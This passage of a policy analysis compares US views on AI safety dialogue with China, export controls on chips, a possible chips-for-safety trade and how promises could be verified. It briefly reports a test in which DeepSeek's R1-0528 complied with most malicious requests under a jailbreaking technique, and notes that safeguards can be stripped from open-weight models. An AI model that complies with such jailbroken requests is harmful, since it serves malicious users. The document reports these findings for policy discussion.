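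### Keeping chips out of the talks

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, says Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, which would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He wants the two governments to discuss how to test AI models for extreme risks. They could compare ways of organising red teams, testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would withhold prompts that extract sensitive data from a model, and any specialist knowledge, for example in biology, that could increase the danger.

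His colleague Matt Sheehan explains in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* why Americans should care about Chinese tests. He says Chinese laboratories test far less for extreme risks than American ones, partly because they already have so many government rules to comply with. Better tests in China would make its models less dangerous to everyone. Sheehan recognises that some tests are risky to share, but he thinks officials can safely exchange fairly general information. Both countries would benefit from that whatever happened to chip sales, so neither would need to offer the other anything in return.

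MacCarthy and Schonander want to remove bargaining from the talks. They borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government explains how it finds and reduces a risk and then decides for itself what to do. Neither government would adopt a test only because the other had. They also reject trading more powerful chips for Chinese limits on open-source models.

They also think American officials should not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is the purpose of the export controls, or to press Chinese companies to stop releasing open models. Beijing would see that as another form of containment, and the US government itself encourages open models at home. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, likewise opposes trading chip access for safety promises. She wants each side to learn what the other fears, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness.

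Some Americans defend the talks in a way that could make Beijing more suspicious. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy, said dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going, what its vulnerabilities are and "how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also supports a fear some Chinese experts already have, that foreigners would use joint tests to gather intelligence.

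The main weakness of parallel exchange is that it may not change what either country does. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a practical reason for this, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, knows more about evaluating advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. China has no agency with a clear mandate to evaluate such models. Experts from the two countries could therefore agree on a good test that no official has the power to require.

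### Talking from strength

Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept real limits on its AI while it thinks it can catch up. He considers three ways to change its mind. Washington could ease the controls and hope that China keeps its word, or wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's priorities. He prefers "maximum pressure", which would work roughly as follows:

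1. Washington closes the loopholes that let Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make them with American equipment.
2. The American lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.
3. Beijing comes to see American AI as a serious danger to its own security.
4. It therefore wants an agreement, because even modest limits on American AI would make China safer.
5. It keeps the agreement because it fears that superior American models would expose any cheating and that Washington would retaliate.

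Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo published during Trump's May visit to Beijing, argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A lead of 12 to 24 months, it says, would give democracies time to set rules. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts but thinks it is most likely to succeed when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage".

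Anthropic also argues that it matters who leads in AI because Chinese safeguards are weak. It cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The test covered only one Chinese model, from 2025.

Bessent also thinks the American lead makes talks possible, but he did not say in May how much of that lead he attributed to export controls, according to Domino Theory.

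An American commentator who met Chinese party advisers and heads of AI laboratories gives some first-hand support for this approach in Townhall (2026). The Chinese participants always complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote access, then about Entity List entries, before asking to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. The commentator concludes that American pressure is working. But this request could also have been a polite way of asking for fewer controls, and the advisers were not negotiating for Beijing.

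McGuire's own history of the Cold War raises a difficulty for his plan. He says that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that they signed two important agreements nine months later. The United States had led in nuclear weapons since 1945, so by this account the lead alone did not produce an agreement until a crisis frightened both sides. This fits the option of waiting for a crisis better than the one he recommends. It is also unclear why Washington would accept limits on its own AI once it was two years ahead and China had, as McGuire says, "little leverage".

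A bigger lead over China would not necessarily give American companies time for safety work. Thorbecke thinks the strongest pressure on the leading American companies since ChatGPT's release has come from one another. In that case, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep racing each other even if every Chinese lab fell two years behind.

### A linkage made in Washington

McGuire wants tighter export controls but doesn't want them discussed in the AI dialogue. These demands are compatible as tactics, since officials can use a policy as pressure while refusing to bargain over it. But his argument still ties safety to the controls. He calls an effective agreement "unattainable" while China still hopes to catch up and does not fear American reprisals, and he relies on tighter controls to change that.

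By the standard applied to Chinese statements, McGuire's argument is an obstacle claim because it treats loose controls as an obstacle to cooperation. It does not make tighter controls a condition for talks, since McGuire would let the dialogue begin at once. Anthropic similarly argues that tighter controls would help secure a lead, which would improve safety engagement.

Americans who defend the controls as a safety measure can't easily accuse Beijing of dragging an unrelated trade dispute into the safety talks, because a Chinese official can reasonably want to discuss a safety measure there. The argument also gives Chinese scholars evidence for their suspicion that American safety proposals protect the American lead. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem by rejecting linkage between the controls and the talks in both directions, and take no side on whether Washington should tighten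 the controls.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese companies that offer cheaper models, and in its memo it asks for action against distillation (training a model on a rival's answers to copy its abilities) and for government help in exporting American AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Congress was debating chip controls when the memo appeared. The company would gain from these measures even if they did nothing for safety. Fudan University's AI governance centre similarly says that in a separate essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the company's early compliance with regulation as an advantage to investors. These interests justify checking Anthropic's claims against other sources, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

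### What tightening costs

Triolo thinks American policy has already damaged safety cooperation. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, he traces the controls to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the chips it needs. Its early supporters worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. By Triolo's account, officials then turned it into a policy against China, whose participation any worldwide safety system would need.

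Triolo expects the harm to grow as AI improves. If each government believes that the first to build human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage, neither will want to slow down for safety, and one might attack the other's data centres to avoid losing. He also says blacklisting already makes it harder for Chinese organisations to take part in international conferences.

Besides admitting that the controls have a drawback, he wants a US-China forum on advanced AI in which Washington could build confidence by easing some of them, such as those on hardware for inference (running a finished model rather than training one). This concession would be smaller than letting China buy the best training chips, but a company that gets more chips for inference can move its other chips to training.

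The US government has already tried something like Triolo's idea, though for other reasons. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and one Triolo considered important for inference. It reversed the decision that July, but official AI talks did not resume for more than a year. This is only weak evidence against his idea, because the administration was not seeking such talks in 2025 and did not present the reversal as a gesture of confidence.

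Triolo also objects to how Anthropic argued for tighter controls. The company's memo attributes China's progress partly to smuggled chips and copied models. In a reply quoted by Domino Theory, Triolo said such language "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", and that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety engagement would survive the diplomatic damage.

The Chinese reaction gives him some support. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the memo "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Anthropic had recommended both, but the article's opening attack left out the offer to talk. The article shows resentment of an American company, but it is not evidence that Beijing withdrew from any meeting.

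Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at Biden's National Security Council, suggests in the ChinaTalk interview that the export controls mostly delayed talks on AI safety. He says Beijing at first gave American requests for talks a "cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy with the controls, but later agreed after realising that talks had little downside and that the world expected leadership from both countries. Triolo's claim that the policy would "preclude" progress on an international safety regime therefore looks too strong, though the talks have so far not produced one.

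Nvidia, AMD, ASML and other suppliers would also benefit from the changes Triolo proposes. His essay puts the cost of the controls to these companies at hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Mallaby's trade

Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023 but changed his mind after an eight-day book tour of China in 2026. He told The Wire China that people kept raising AI safety unprompted in about thirty conversations there. He had expected otherwise because Biden administration officials had told him that the Chinese did not care about it.

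He would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he calls loosening or removing them "a trade worth considering" if it would help secure an agreement. He argues that the controls give Washington little, because they have left China only about six months behind. He also argues that because Chinese companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, criminals and terrorists could soon have a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model, and nobody can switch it off.

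Mallaby imagines an agreement similar to the nuclear non-proliferation system. Both governments would review advanced models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow open weights for dangerous ones. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none has the chips and software to develop advanced AI independently.

McGuire replied to him in a podcast debate, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that no government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so Washington need not give China anything in return for helping to prevent it. He pointed out that the United States quietly worked with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, while the two countries competed in almost every other way.

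Mallaby expects Chinese leaders to restrict a Mythos-like model at home to protect their own networks. That makes a concession harder to justify, but he still sees a danger that China might keep such a model from its own public while letting companies release it abroad, where it would mostly hurt Western countries. A deal would be worthwhile only if it covered that case.

He readily admits that the evidence from his trip is limited. A Chinese publisher invited him, and he met mainly researchers and executives. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating.

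Mallaby's case for the trade also contains a tension. He says that the controls hardly stop China, so Washington would lose little by giving them up. But if they hardly matter, Beijing has little reason to offer much for their removal. The controls could still harm China more than they benefit the United States, which would partly resolve the tension. Mallaby stresses how badly they disrupted important Chinese companies and that China experiences them as "an act of aggression".

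### What would 75,000 chips buy?

To estimate how much computing power a trade might involve, suppose that a Chinese company receives 75,000 H200s, the reported limit for one customer, and uses them all to train a model for 90 days.

- At full speed, 75,000 chips performing 10¹⁵ operations a second each would manage 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, the rate falls to 3 × 10¹⁹.
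- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

This estimate uses the H200's speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a company that trained partly in 8 bits could do better.

For comparison, Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. The Chinese company could perform about six training runs of that size in three months. It probably could not match the largest runs of 2026, because the leading laboratories have expanded greatly since 2024. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips at first, which by the same calculation could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about four-fifths of the Llama run.

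A real buyer would also need many of its chips to serve customers. But the chips would still work after the 90 days, and if used the same way for a year, they could perform more than 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

Washington has already agreed to license H200s in return for money, so it could not easily offer the same licenses in exchange for a safety promise. It would have to offer something more, such as a higher limit, an end to the fee or access to Blackwell chips. Even then, Beijing might not value the offer highly. Gewirtz says that Chinese regulators stop companies from buying Nvidia chips because they worry that the purchases would give Washington leverage.

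### What could China promise in return?

In exchange, Washington would want a promise whose fulfilment it could observe. The table compares four possibilities.

| Chinese promise | What Washington could see | What it could miss | How Beijing could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests with every major model | Whether the results appear | Weak tests or omitted failures | Publish nothing with the next model |
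| Keep the weights of dangerous models private | Any public release | Theft, secret sharing, use by the state | Allow a release, which nobody could undo |
| Review models before release | The law and any published decisions | How strictly officials apply it | Change the law or approve everything |
| Limit the size of training runs | Very little without monitoring inside data centres | Secret runs | Start a larger run |

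A promise to keep weights private is closest to what Mallaby wants, and a public breach would be obvious. Keeping weights private would reduce the danger of misuse, but Washington would learn less about how dangerous Chinese models are. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, CAISI can download the model and test it without anyone's permission. If the weights were private, American testers would have to use the company's online service or ask for access.

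The two concessions would also differ in how easily each side could reverse them. Washington could stop further deliveries but could not recall chips already in Chinese data centres. McGuire estimates that a halt in exports would take a few years to have its full effect. China could break most of these promises within a day. It would also have losses it could not recover, including customers its companies gave up by holding models back, but those losses would not compensate Washington for the chips.

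Washington could make the exchange less lopsided by delivering chips in small batches and pausing if China broke its word. It could also let Chinese companies rent chips in American data centres. McGuire noted that Washington could in principle shut these off instantly, but Mallaby asked how it would know which accounts were Chinese. The November 2026 rule requires providers to check this more carefully, but officials would have to license exceptions to it for such a deal. Beijing already worries about leverage, and would be even less happy with rented chips that Washington could shut off than with chips it owned.

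### Where the four responses part

| Authors | Do the controls work? | Do safety talks need goodwill? | Can Washington check what China promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer; MacCarthy and Schonander | Their case does not depend on it | Little for technical exchanges, more for red lines | Little to check, because they seek no bargain |
| McGuire | Yes, and they would work better without loopholes | No, pressure matters more | Not at present |
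| Anthropic | Yes, but loopholes weaken them | A lead matters more | No answer in its memo |
| Triolo | No, and they speed up China's own efforts | Yes | Perhaps, through a network of testing institutes |
| Mallaby | They slow China a little | It helps, but talks can start without it | Uncertain, but worth trying |

McGuire, Mallaby and Anthropic roughly agree on how far behind China is in AI. McGuire says eight months, Mallaby six or fewer, and Anthropic at least several. Mallaby thinks a lag of a few months matters less than how fast a country puts AI to use. McGuire answers that US chip controls constrain China more as models need more computing power, and that no country could make up for a lag of 18 to 24 months by deploying AI faster.

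Figures on chip production support McGuire. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". How long the advantage needs to last is uncertain. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 when he wrote in January 2025, whereas his company's memo describes 2028. Each postponement gives China more time to build its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips long before the controls and still lags.

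McGuire expects fear of falling behind to bring Beijing to an agreement, while Triolo expects the same fear to make Beijing race harder. MacCarthy and Schonander think experts can exchange testing methods now, but that agreed red lines should wait until the two sides have built a minimum of trust. Mallaby thinks the controls hurt relations, but that Washington can try to open talks while they remain in place. His proposal leaves any offer to ease them until late in the negotiation.

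McGuire says that any agreement reached now would be "impossible to verify". His plan assumes that with a larger lead, American AI would be good enough to catch China cheating, but he doesn't explain how a better model would reveal what happens inside a closed Chinese data centre. If it could not, Washington would face the same verification problem under maximum pressure as under a trade.

Mallaby answers doubts about Chinese honesty by pointing out that the United States still made agreements with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who put missiles in Cuba. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear weapon, but Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who has debated the subject with Mallaby, objects that AI has so many legitimate uses that a treaty could hardly define the forbidden ones.

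Washington would also have trouble offering China the same checks in return. According to the Asia Society, a June 2026 executive order encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, but developers may refuse. The tests focus on hacking, and the benchmark is classified. Chinese officials who asked for proof that American companies were complying with an agreement would, for now, have to rely on Washington's assurances.
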